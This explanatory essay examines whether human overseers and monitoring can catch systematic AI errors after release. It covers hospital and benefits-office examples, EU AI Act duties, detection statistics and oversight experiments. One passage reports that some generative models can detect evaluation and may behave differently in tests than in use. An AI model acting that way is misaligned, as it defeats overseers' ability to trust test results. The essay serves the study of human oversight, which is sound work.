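# Can human overseers detect systematic AI errors that appear only after release?

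## Systematic errors and the people meant to catch them

Hospitals and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide which patients to treat first and which benefit claims need further review. Developers usually test a system on past cases with known answers before its release, or deployment, which is when the system or a change to it starts to serve real cases. These tests find many errors, but some systems pass them all and then are repeatedly wrong for the same kind of person. Partly for this reason, organisations appoint overseers to notice and correct a system's errors, and European law will soon require this for riskier uses. Whether overseers notice an error depends heavily on what kind of error it is and what they get to see.

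A systematic error recurs because of a fixed cause and so affects a whole class of cases. In a hypothetical hospital, a model estimates each discharged patient's chance of an unplanned return within thirty days, and each morning a nurse phones the twenty patients with the highest scores. Occasionally a clerk mistypes a blood pressure and one patient lands in the wrong place on the list. This error is random, because the next slip will affect someone else and may push the score the other way. The model also makes a systematic error. Its developers built it from the hospital's own admissions file, but patients from outlying villages who fall ill again mostly go to a smaller hospital nearer home. In the file they look as if they had recovered, so the model ranks them too low and will continue to do so until somebody changes it.

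The cause is somewhere in the pipeline, the chain of steps from raw data through processing and model to a decision or output. One line of code in the pipeline counts returns. If the programmer forgets a bracket in that line, she has made a syntactic error, a violation of the programming language's rules, which a machine can find without knowing what the program is for. A line that counts returns to only one hospital breaks none of those rules. It is a silent semantic fault, a mistake in what the program does that produces no crash or warning. A linter, a tool that checks code for known problem patterns without running it, has little information for detecting this fault because nothing in the line indicates that the villages exist.

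Research on deep learning libraries, the shared code from which engineers build models, makes the same split by symptom. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) separates crash bugs, which produce an error message or make the program hang, from silent bugs, whose only trace may be an incorrect output. A silent bug can therefore also be in a library that the hospital's engineers used but did not write. Some systematic errors involve no faulty code, because the code worked as intended until conditions in the world changed.

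To call any of the model's scores wrong, someone needs the ground truth, the correct answer for the case. In the hospital it arrives thirty days late, and for the villagers it may never arrive. A case with a known correct answer is called "labelled". *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists missing ground truth among the barriers to checking whether a released system still works. It quotes one group of researchers who describe such labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". This causes much of the difficulty with oversight, because an overseer without the correct answer can only look for signs that something is wrong.

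### How an error gets past the tests

Four different things can let a systematic error through, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The test data may share the fault. Say that 1,000 of the hospital's test patients come from the villages, and that within thirty days 200 of them returned to some hospital but only 50 returned to this one. The test file counts only those 50, so it gives villagers a return rate of 5 percent instead of 20. A model that predicts 5 percent for them will match the file exactly and score far better than one that predicts the true rate. More testing on this file won't reveal the fault, and a bigger file of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise. To find the fault, somebody has to compare the file with outside records, such as the smaller hospital's admissions.

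A sound test can also fail to cover the people a system is later used on. If the hospital repairs its labels and then opens a maternity ward, the old test does not cover new mothers. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' data protection authority, says it is a common mistake to assume that systems will only meet the conditions their designers planned for. Its example is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. The EDPS attributes the failure to unusual light and to obstacles that were rare in the training data.

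The mismatch may exist from the first day or develop later through drift, a change after release in the incoming cases or in how those cases relate to the correct answer. A winter flu wave that fills the wards with older patients changes the incoming cases. A new home-care service that halves returns among patients whose records look the same as before changes the relation between case and answer, which is harder to see because the inputs haven't changed. Rao and colleagues note that some generative models, which write text or make images, can detect that they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in use.

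Errors can also arise because the system changes after the hospital has tested it. A supplier's update might drop one code from the medication list, so that patients on a certain blood thinner appear in the model's input as taking no medicine. The original test results would not show this error because they describe the earlier version. Participants in the NIST workshops described the strain of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure they could monitor each new feature before it went live. The hospital can rerun the old tests after every update, but they will reveal the error only if they include enough patients on that blood thinner.

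Finally, a system's decisions can change the data collected later. Suppose the nurse's calls work. Of 100 patients whom the model scored at 40 percent, only 25 come back, because she caught their problems early. A year later, an engineer retrains the model on the new records. Similar patients now have a return rate of 25 percent in the data, so the new model ranks them lower and they stop getting calls. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of research on predictions that change what they predict, calls this a model feedback loop: the data used to train or check a model depend on decisions that people based on its earlier predictions. The effect may become observable only after the model has been in use for some time, because no test before release can contain data that the released model has influenced.

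A loop like this can both cause harm and hide it. If staff take a high score to mean that a phone call would be wasted, and call other patients instead, those with high scores will return more often than before, and the model will look as accurate as ever. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) formally describes a set of medical models whose use harms a group of patients, but whose discrimination, the ability to score patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, stays good after release.

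The paper's second result concerns calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates. A model that is well calibrated both before and after release is useless for decisions, because using it has changed nothing in the data. In the hospital example, if patients scored at 40 percent returned 40 percent of the time before the calls began, and still do, the calls achieved nothing. Worsening calibration can therefore be a sign that a model is useful. Anyone who watches only accuracy after release could easily mistake a useful model for a failing one, or a useless model for a good one.

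### Who sees what

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They stress that an organisation has to assign the role to particular people and train them for it. In the hospital, at least three people could hold the role, and they would look at quite different things.

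The engineer reviews the pipeline's code, the definition of each data field and the test results. Only she could find the line that counts local returns before it affects any patient. But to do so, she would have to know that villagers go elsewhere when they fall ill, and that information isn't on her screen.

The nurse sees one decision at a time. She has the score and the record, speaks to the patient by phone, and may well hear that somebody's neighbour spent last week in the other hospital. But she doesn't see the patients whom the model wrongly ranked low, because the error keeps them off her list. Even when a village patient does reach her with a puzzling score, one odd case looks much like a random error. How many such cases she would need to see before noticing a pattern is a statistical question.

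The analyst's work is monitoring, which means measuring a system repeatedly after release, across many cases. He sees totals, and if he thought to split them by home address, he could discover that villagers make up a tenth of all discharges but receive one call in fifty. He would still have to rule out that villagers are healthier, and if he checks that against the admissions file, he will wrongly conclude that they are.

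Gaube and colleagues divide oversight somewhat differently, into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. The nurse works in the real-time layer. The engineer and the analyst would both fall mostly under systemic oversight, which covers redesigning and retraining a system as well as watching it over many cases. For systematic errors, it seems useful to distinguish the two, because the engineer sees the causes but not the effects, while the analyst sees only the effects. The compliance layer consists of people who enforce rules and contracts, and they may draw on anyone's findings. One person can also fill several roles. Adding overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. When the researchers applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between two people who both formally held it.

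Three rates describe an overseer's decisions. Suppose the nurse reviews 100 scores, of which 10 are wrong. She flags 4 of the wrong ones and 9 of the 90 correct ones, and changes every score she flags. Her catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that she flags, is 40 percent. Her false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that she flags, is 10 percent. Her override rate, the share of all outputs that she rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly, is 13 percent. A colleague who changes 13 correct scores and misses all 10 wrong ones has the same override rate, so this rate is the least useful of the three for judging whether anyone is catching errors. It is also the easiest to get, because hospitals can read it from their logs, while the other two require knowing which scores were wrong.

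Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. People often blame it for a low catch rate, but overseers can also miss errors without it. According to the EDPS, the bias can arise when operators trust the system's apparent expertise, especially on specialised data, or hesitate to override it for fear of the consequences if the system later proves right. For monitoring to succeed, according to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must be available and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. Automation bias interferes with noticing and interpreting. In the case of the villagers, the nurse never received the information, and training in critical thinking would not have given it to her.

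The EDPS briefing treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. That is surely right for a single dangerous output, but much less clear for an error that leaves every output looking reasonable on its own.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act treats oversight and monitoring separately. In the European Commission's current text, *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider, roughly the developer, must enable them, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. *Article 72* requires providers to run a documented monitoring system that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout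 the system's lifetime. Neither article binds in practice yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the core duties for high-risk systems, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The postponement does not name Article 72, but that article has providers check compliance with requirements that are postponed.

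Article 14 seems to be written mainly for someone like the nurse, and Article 72 for someone like the analyst, though this analyst works for the provider and may depend on data from the hospital. Article 26 partly connects the two by requiring deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system's operation, and to inform the provider where relevant. Article 72 itself does not specify how a provider should obtain ground truth; the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Many existing tools may also remain exempt for a long time, because a high-risk system already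 on the market when the duties start to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

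## What a person who sees one decision at a time can infer

When a system's outputs are plainly right or wrong, it is easiest to work out how many cases an overseer needs to see before a pattern becomes visible. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to mark each claim as complete or incomplete. A caseworker sees one claim at a time with its mark, and accepts or changes the mark.

### Counting known errors

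The caseworker's task is easiest when he can learn the right answer to each claim. Suppose he picks 100 claims at random, phones the claimants to establish the right answers, and finds that the AI made no mistakes. If the system errs in a share p of all claims, the chance of finding no error in n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n, so after 100 checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

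Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of the rule when some were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their keyhole operations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the upper limit is too pessimistic to serve as an estimate of the risk, and that combining several such figures compounds the pessimism. But the upper limit is the right number for an overseer who, as is mostly the case, wants to know how large a fault could have escaped the check.

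A fault can easily be smaller than that limit. One that affects 0.8 percent of claims would affect 2,000 a year in an office that handles 250,000, yet a random check of 100 claims would contain no example of it about 45 percent of the time (0.992^100 ≈ 0.45). The caseworker would need to check about 373 claims to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

Most systems make some errors even when they work as intended, so the practical question is usually whether the error rate has gone up. Suppose it was 4 percent and an update doubles it to 8. The caseworker wants a rule that raises a false alarm only 5 percent of the time if nothing has changed, and that detects the doubling 80 percent of the time if it has happened. (Statisticians would describe this as a one-sided 5 percent level and 80 percent power.) NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the agency's statistics handbook,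 gives the formula:

n ≥ [ (1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. Dividing each square root by √n gives the typical distance that chance moves the observed rate from the true one. The alarm line must be 1.645 of these distances above the old rate to keep false alarms at 5 percent, and 0.842 of them below the new rate to catch the rise 80 percent of the time. For rates of 4 and 8 percent, the top of the fraction is 0.551 and the bottom is 0.04, which makes n about 190. Among 190 claims, the caseworker would expect about 8 errors at the old rate and 15 at the new one, and he should raise the alarm at 13. NIST also gives a correction for small numbers, which adds 25 claims.

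A caseworker who learns the truth about one claim a day will need 190 working days, or about nine months, to gather enough evidence. Fifty caseworkers who learn at the same rate and pool their results will need four days. If each of the fifty handles 20 claims a day, the update produces 40 additional wrong marks a day across the office. The office would make about 7,600 of them before the lone caseworker had enough evidence, and about 160 before the group did.

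The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of pooling because it assumes that the fault affects everyone's claims equally. If the error rate doubles in only one caseworker's district, the pooled rate rises from 4 to 4.08 percent, and the group would need about 370,000 checked claims to detect the change, which would take about thirty years. Someone therefore has to split the pooled results by district, age and so on. Each split adds another chance of a false alarm, as does each repetition of the test, so people who monitor a rate continuously use control charts, which are designed for repeated checks. The figure of 190 also assumes that the old error rate is known. If nobody measured it, the office needs roughly 435 checked claims from before the update and another 435 from after it.

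### Counting overrides

In many offices nobody phones the claimants. What the office does have is a log of every mark that a caseworker changed, and it may hope that overrides will rise when errors do. With p for the error rate, h for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate:

override rate = p·h + (1 − p)·f

The first term covers wrong marks that the caseworker changes, and the second covers correct marks that he changes by mistake. The formula can be rearranged as f + p·(h − f), so any change in the error rate is multiplied by h − f before it appears in the log's override rate. If the caseworker changes 40 percent of wrong marks and 5 percent of correct ones, h − f is 0.35, and a rise of 4 points in the error rate raises the override rate by only 1.4 points. These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts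 caught 44 percent of planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10 percent, which would make the office's task even harder.

| What the office counts | At 4% errors | At 8% errors | Claims needed to see the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known errors | 4.0% | 8.0% | about 190 |
| Overrides (h = 40%, f = 5%) | 6.4% | 7.8% | about 2,000 |
| Overrides (h = 44%, f = 10%) | 11.4% | 12.7% | about 3,500 |
| Overrides (h = 5%, f = 5%) | 5.0% | 5.0% | no number is enough |

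In the last row, the caseworker changes wrong marks exactly as often as correct ones, so the office can't learn anything about the error rate from his overrides, no matter how many it collects.

One advantage of overrides is that every claim adds to the count. At 20 claims a day, one caseworker reaches 2,000 in about five months, sooner than he would collect 190 known answers at one a day. The bigger difficulty is that the override rate also depends on how strict or trusting the caseworker is. If the error rate stays at 4 percent but he becomes slightly stricter, raising his false alarm rate from 5 to 6.5 percent, the override rate rises from 6.4 to 7.8 percent, just as if errors had doubled. If errors do double but he becomes more trusting, so that his catch rate falls from 40 to 22.5 percent, the override rate stays at 6.4 percent.

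*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation at two British hospital trusts in which readers accepted or rejected an AI system's findings on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, the acceptance rate estimated by the fitted model rose from about 70 percent to a little over 80 percent. The vendors had not updated the AI, and the researchers had drawn the X-rays at random from a fixed set, so the readers had probably changed. But without ground truth, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the system or had begun to check it less. The trend is based on four readers, and one reader's acceptance rate fell.

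Systematic errors pose a worse problem. The formula uses a single catch rate, averaged over all kinds of error, but a new fault may produce errors unlike those the caseworker is used to catching. Suppose he still catches 40 percent of the old errors, but the update adds 4 points of new ones that look ordinary, and he changes those no more often than he changes correct marks. The override rate is then 6.4 percent both before and after the update, although the system is wrong twice as often after it. Health-care guidance tends to recommend watching overrides. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* includes them in its list of indicators, and *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* names frequent overrides as a practical warning sign. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but a steady rate is very weak evidence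 that a system still works.

Counting an AI system's decisions can reveal a large fault even when no one knows which decisions were correct. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, two screening services measured how often a newly installed AI system recommended calling women back for further tests. After about two weeks the rates were 11.3 and 12.3 percent, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human reader, and the team changed the system's threshold. The rates varied so much from week to week that the researchers thought gradual drift would be hard to detect.

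### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Whether a caseworker catches an error depends on how well he can tell wrong outputs from correct ones and how suspicious he has to be before he acts. Signal detection theory separates these two factors. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed using it to study what helps overseers detect errors, including unfair outputs. Somebody has to choose a standard of fairness before outputs can be classed as unfair.

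In this theory, each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that it is wrong. Wrong outputs give more on average, but the bell curves for wrong and correct outputs overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The overseer flags an output when the evidence reaches a threshold, and Langer and colleagues call the tendency to set this threshold high or low "response bias". Sensitivity and the threshold can both be calculated from the catch rate, h, and the false alarm rate, f. If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share x of the area below it, then d′ = z(h) − z(f). For the caseworker with a 40 percent catch rate and a 5 percent false alarm rate, d′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.4.

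Accuracy alone would hide this ability. When 4 percent of marks are wrong, a colleague who accepts everything without reading it is right on 96 percent of claims. The caseworker is right on only 92.8 percent, because his false alarms outnumber the errors he catches. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly criticizes studies that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI, because these measures do not reveal whether a system's design has shifted people's thresholds.

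Where the threshold ought to be depends on how common errors are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard result to people who check AI-assisted work. Roughly, a checker should flag an output only if the evidence is more typical of wrong outputs than of correct ones by at least this factor:

(share correct ÷ share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

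If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad and half of all marks are wrong, the factor is 1, and a caseworker with a d′ of 1.4 who follows the rule will catch 76 percent of errors. If only 4 percent of marks are wrong, the factor is 24, and the same caseworker should catch about 6 percent. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that someone is lazy or biased towards the machine. An employer can make it rational to catch more errors by treating misses as more serious. At that error rate, someone who catches 40 percent with 5 percent false alarms is behaving as if a miss were about six times as bad as a false alarm. But the right threshold also depends on the current error rate, which the caseworker doesn't know. If an update doubles the errors, he will keep using a threshold suited to the old system until he gets evidence of the change.

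People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7 percent of targets when they appeared in half of the trials, 16 percent when they appeared in a tenth, and 30 percent when they appeared in a hundredth. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same pattern among radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that only about 1 percent of cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all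 six in the laboratory.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a shift in threshold, which would fit the theory. I doubt that the shift explains the whole difference.

The published rates imply that sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the laboratory. These figures are rough because they are based on 50 cancers, and the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. People who rarely find anything may also search less thoroughly, and flagging cases more readily would not fix that.

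Planted test cases are the obvious remedy. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one trial out of ten. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, each followed by feedback, made the students better at finding the other Ts. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. This seriously limits an office that plants wrong marks among its claims, because it can copy only the faults it already knows about, and practice on those may do little to help people find a fault that nobody has thought of.

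### Effort, attention and skill

Careful checking also takes time, and it becomes less worthwhile as a system improves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through an example, which it then tests on AI reviewers instead of people. Checking every line of a short financial brief takes 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours. At an error rate of 4 percent, a full check saves an average of 24 minutes, which is less than the check takes. At 8 percent, it saves 48 minutes. The break-even point is 4.5 percent. A reviewer who sensibly skips full checks at 4 percent should resume them if the rate doubles, but without those checks she lacks her best way of noticing the increase.

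Accuracy bonuses are a poor way to keep her checking when the AI rarely errs. If the AI errs in 4 percent of cases and she catches 40 percent of the errors, the accuracy of the finished work rises from 96 to 97.6 percent. If the AI errs in 0.4 percent of cases, the same catch rate raises accuracy only from 99.6 to 99.76 percent, so the bonus would have to pay ten times as much per percentage point to reward the same effort. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

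Psychologists recognised much of this problem long before current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators of chemical plants and other automated processes, whose remaining job was to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

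Bainbridge's argument about skill is probably more relevant to the caseworker, who reads a new claim every few minutes. Operators lose manual skills they don't use and retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills. In signal detection terms, automation reduces sensitivity by removing the practice that maintains it. A caseworker who has assessed claims for ten years without AI may still recognise a wrong mark, while a new recruit who has only reviewed marks has much less to compare them with.

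Bainbridge also identified a problem that training cannot solve. If an organisation installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for a task, then asking a human to judge whether each of the computer's decisions is right is, in her words, "an impossible task". Her argument seems to apply fully to a model that predicts hospital returns better than any nurse, and much less to the benefits office, where the caseworker could find the right answer with a phone call if he had the time.

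*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and ask a user to approve some of them. Users who approve one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve, and the paper argues that long use also erodes the critical thinking that oversight depends on. This position paper describes some of the evidence for this erosion as initial or emerging.

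### What one case can reveal

All the sample sizes above assume that each case yields only a right-or-wrong result. A person who reads a claim or speaks to a patient learns far more. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply of sorts to Bainbridge's paper, argues that the variability of human performance, which specialists tend to treat as a liability, is an asset that their own solutions depend on. One example is an overseer who departs from the routine because something seems odd.

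A single output is sometimes enough to make a systematic error likely. Suppose the caseworker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that last night's update broke the system. If a broken system makes twice as many ordinary marking errors, seeing one should raise his estimate only to about 2 percent. But a claimant with a birth date in 1875 might appear once in 100,000 claims in a working system and once in 100 in a broken one, so seeing one should raise his estimate to about 91 percent. He doesn't need a sample of 190 claims to notice this kind of error, but he does need somebody to report it to.

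A human reviewer is most useful for catching faults that produce impossible values, such as shifted columns, confused units or dates in the wrong format. Bainbridge advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously", and warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. Many data pipelines hide failures in a similar way when they replace a missing value with a typical one. If the laboratory feed breaks, for example, every patient receives an average blood result and the scores look normal.

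An absurd output also changes how people treat the system, though perhaps not for long. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate after it failed at an easy task than at a hard one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants working with an AI agent fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer should report a strange output immediately instead of resolving to be more careful.

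Outside knowledge can also expose an error that looks plausible on the screen. In the earlier example of an update that drops a blood thinner from the medication list, the nurse might know from the phone call that a patient takes the drug. If her screen shows the model's inputs, she can see that the drug is missing. If it shows only a score of 18 percent when the correct score is 24, nothing on it conflicts with what she knows. Social workers in a child-welfare system, who also had access to information beyond the score, have overridden wrong risk scores. But people who can override wrong scores can also override correct ones on a hunch, so outside knowledge improves oversight only if it raises the catch rate by more than the false alarm rate.

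Errors in probabilities are the hardest to detect from a single decision. The hospital's model gives villagers a 5 percent chance of returning when the true figure is 20 percent. Most villagers won't return under either figure, and one who does return doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because a 5 percent chance allows for some returns. But if a patient mentions that people from the villages go to the smaller hospital when they fall ill again, the nurse has learned the probable cause of the error and where to look for evidence of it.

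With that hint, the analyst would need far fewer discharges to detect the error. Suppose villagers make up a tenth of discharges, and the model is right about everybody else, who also return 20 percent of the time. Across all patients, the model predicts a return rate of 18.5 percent and the actual rate is 20 percent. Detecting that gap takes about 4,200 discharges, by the same formula as before. Among villagers alone, the model predicts 5 percent and the actual rate is 20 percent, so about 22 patients are enough if the analyst gets their outcomes from both hospitals.

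## Experiments on whether reviewers notice when an AI goes wrong

Sample sizes show how soon an overseer could notice a failing system if they knew the right answers and counted the errors. Most overseers do neither, so experiments are needed to find out what people notice in practice. Researchers who decide in advance which outputs will be wrong can measure exactly what share of the errors reviewers catch, which a hospital or benefits office can rarely do. In one experiment published in late 2026, doctors and medical students used an AI that got worse as they worked. In another published around the same time, programmers reviewed AI-written code, some of which contained faults that the automated checks did not catch.

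### An AI that got worse during use

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. An AI system gave a recommendation on each sound. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had malfunctioned.

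Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they listened. The other half had to listen and commit to an answer first, then could change it after seeing the recommendation. Psychologists call answering first "cognitive forcing", because it makes people think about a case before the machine's answer can sway them. It also let the researchers measure how well that half did without help.

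Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Unassisted accuracy did not fall significantly, so the sounds had probably not become harder. In the first block, the participants did worse than the AI, which was right 90 percent of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the judge-first group did before it saw the recommendations. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: a person with an AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants never met both standards in the same block.

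The last block is the easiest to interpret because every recommendation in it was wrong, so a participant who had already judged a sound correctly could only do worse by following the AI. The participants rejected 58 percent of these recommendations, not much better than deciding by coin toss.

After the session, 6 of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) reported a decline. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the two researchers who sorted the written answers agreed only moderately before they discussed their differences. The study also had no comparison group whose AI stayed at 90 percent, so it is unclear how many people would have reported a decline that had not happened.

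### What ten known answers would have revealed

Anyone who knew the right answers could have detected the failure within one block, because a system that is 90 percent accurate gets five or fewer of ten answers right only about 0.16 percent of the time.

| Block | AI's correct answers | Chance that a 90% accurate system does this badly | Expected disagreements with a doctor who is right 75% of the time |
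|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 65% | 3 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 1.3% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 0.16% | 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 7.5 |

The participants never learned the right answers, but those who judged first could partly make up for this by seeing how often the AI disagreed with them. The last column of the table gives the expected number of disagreements for a doctor who is 75 percent accurate without help (an assumed figure) and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. A rise from three disagreements to five could easily be chance. If nothing had changed, seven or more would happen only about 1 percent of the time, so by the last block such a doctor would have fairly strong evidence that something was wrong.

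That evidence would not tell her whether the AI or her own hearing was at fault. If she believes that the AI is 96 percent accurate and that she is 75 percent accurate, she should expect the AI to be right in eight out of nine disagreements. Deferring to it is then quite reasonable, and her mistake is to keep believing the 96 percent figure. Something like this may have happened in the experiment. The judge-first group became less confident in their own first answers, although these were no less accurate than before. Participants' ratings of their trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale where 3 meant "neutral", even though the system was by then wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question themselves instead of the AI.

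An analyst who could see everyone's decisions would have noticed the failure much more easily. Participants rejected 58 percent of recommendations in the last block, while their accuracy in the first block implies that they rejected between 9 and 29 percent there. With 480 decisions per block, the increase would be obvious even to an analyst who knew nothing about heart sounds. Overrides are a poor signal of faults that look ordinary, but this failure was large enough that the override rate would have revealed it. Most of the participants who overrode the system still did not report that it had got worse, so correcting individual outputs and noticing that a system is failing seem to be partly separate skills.

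People respond to a high error rate when they can see the errors. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* reports an experiment in which 577 people worked with an AI that generated diagrams and made errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of cases. Those who saw more errors used it less. Errors in a diagram are often obvious at a glance, but a doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur has no clear evidence that the AI is wrong.

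The heart-sound experiment has several limits. The AI declined in the same order for every participant, so tiredness or practice might have affected the results, although tiredness is unlikely to explain those of the judge-first group, whose unassisted accuracy stayed stable. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. The decline took place within 40 sounds, and participants had no patient to examine or colleague to ask. A real fault might be subtler, but a hospital would have months to notice it.

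Perhaps most importantly, the participants' job was to classify sounds. They rated their trust after every fifth sound, but the researchers did not ask them to watch the system as a whole. The experiment therefore measures whether people notice a failing system while they are busy with another task. Many doctors work under similar conditions, but an overseer with clear instructions and a tally sheet might do considerably better.

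### When the AI is right

An overseer can also make a good system worse. In the first block, the participants were 81 percent accurate, 9 points below the AI. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found a larger loss in lie detection. People who saw the verdicts of a model that was 90 percent accurate reached only 76 percent, even though the researchers had shown them the model's accuracy and its confidence. With a poor model, people reached 57 percent, slightly better than chance.

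The heart-sound figures give a rough estimate of when this kind of oversight improves accuracy. Suppose a system is either right 90 percent of the time or always wrong, as in the first and last blocks. Overseers like these participants would lower accuracy by about 9 points while the system works and raise it by 58 points when it fails. They would therefore improve overall accuracy only if the system failed completely for more than about 13 percent of cases. The estimate treats all errors as equally harmful and leaves out the most valuable thing an overseer could do, which is to notice the failure and have the system switched off. Most participants, however, did not report a failure even when asked about changes.

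### Code that passed its checks

Unlike the doctors, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* could test the outputs they were reviewing. Each of the 36 participants used an AI agent to write six short Python functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a defect that made the automated checks fail, and one with a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

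One function added up gym members' charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so the balance would be too high for every member with a refund. This is a small example of a systematic error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

In the first round, participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28 percent). The researchers then showed them how their first three solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent). Nine of the 12 participants who had the refund error fixed it, but only 1 of 12 fixed a function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The average catch rate in an experiment like this therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers choose.

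In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant checked the agent's work beyond the compulsory automated checks. The problem was mostly what they checked. In 23 cases they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could reveal the defect. One participant later said of the supplied tests and the automated checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

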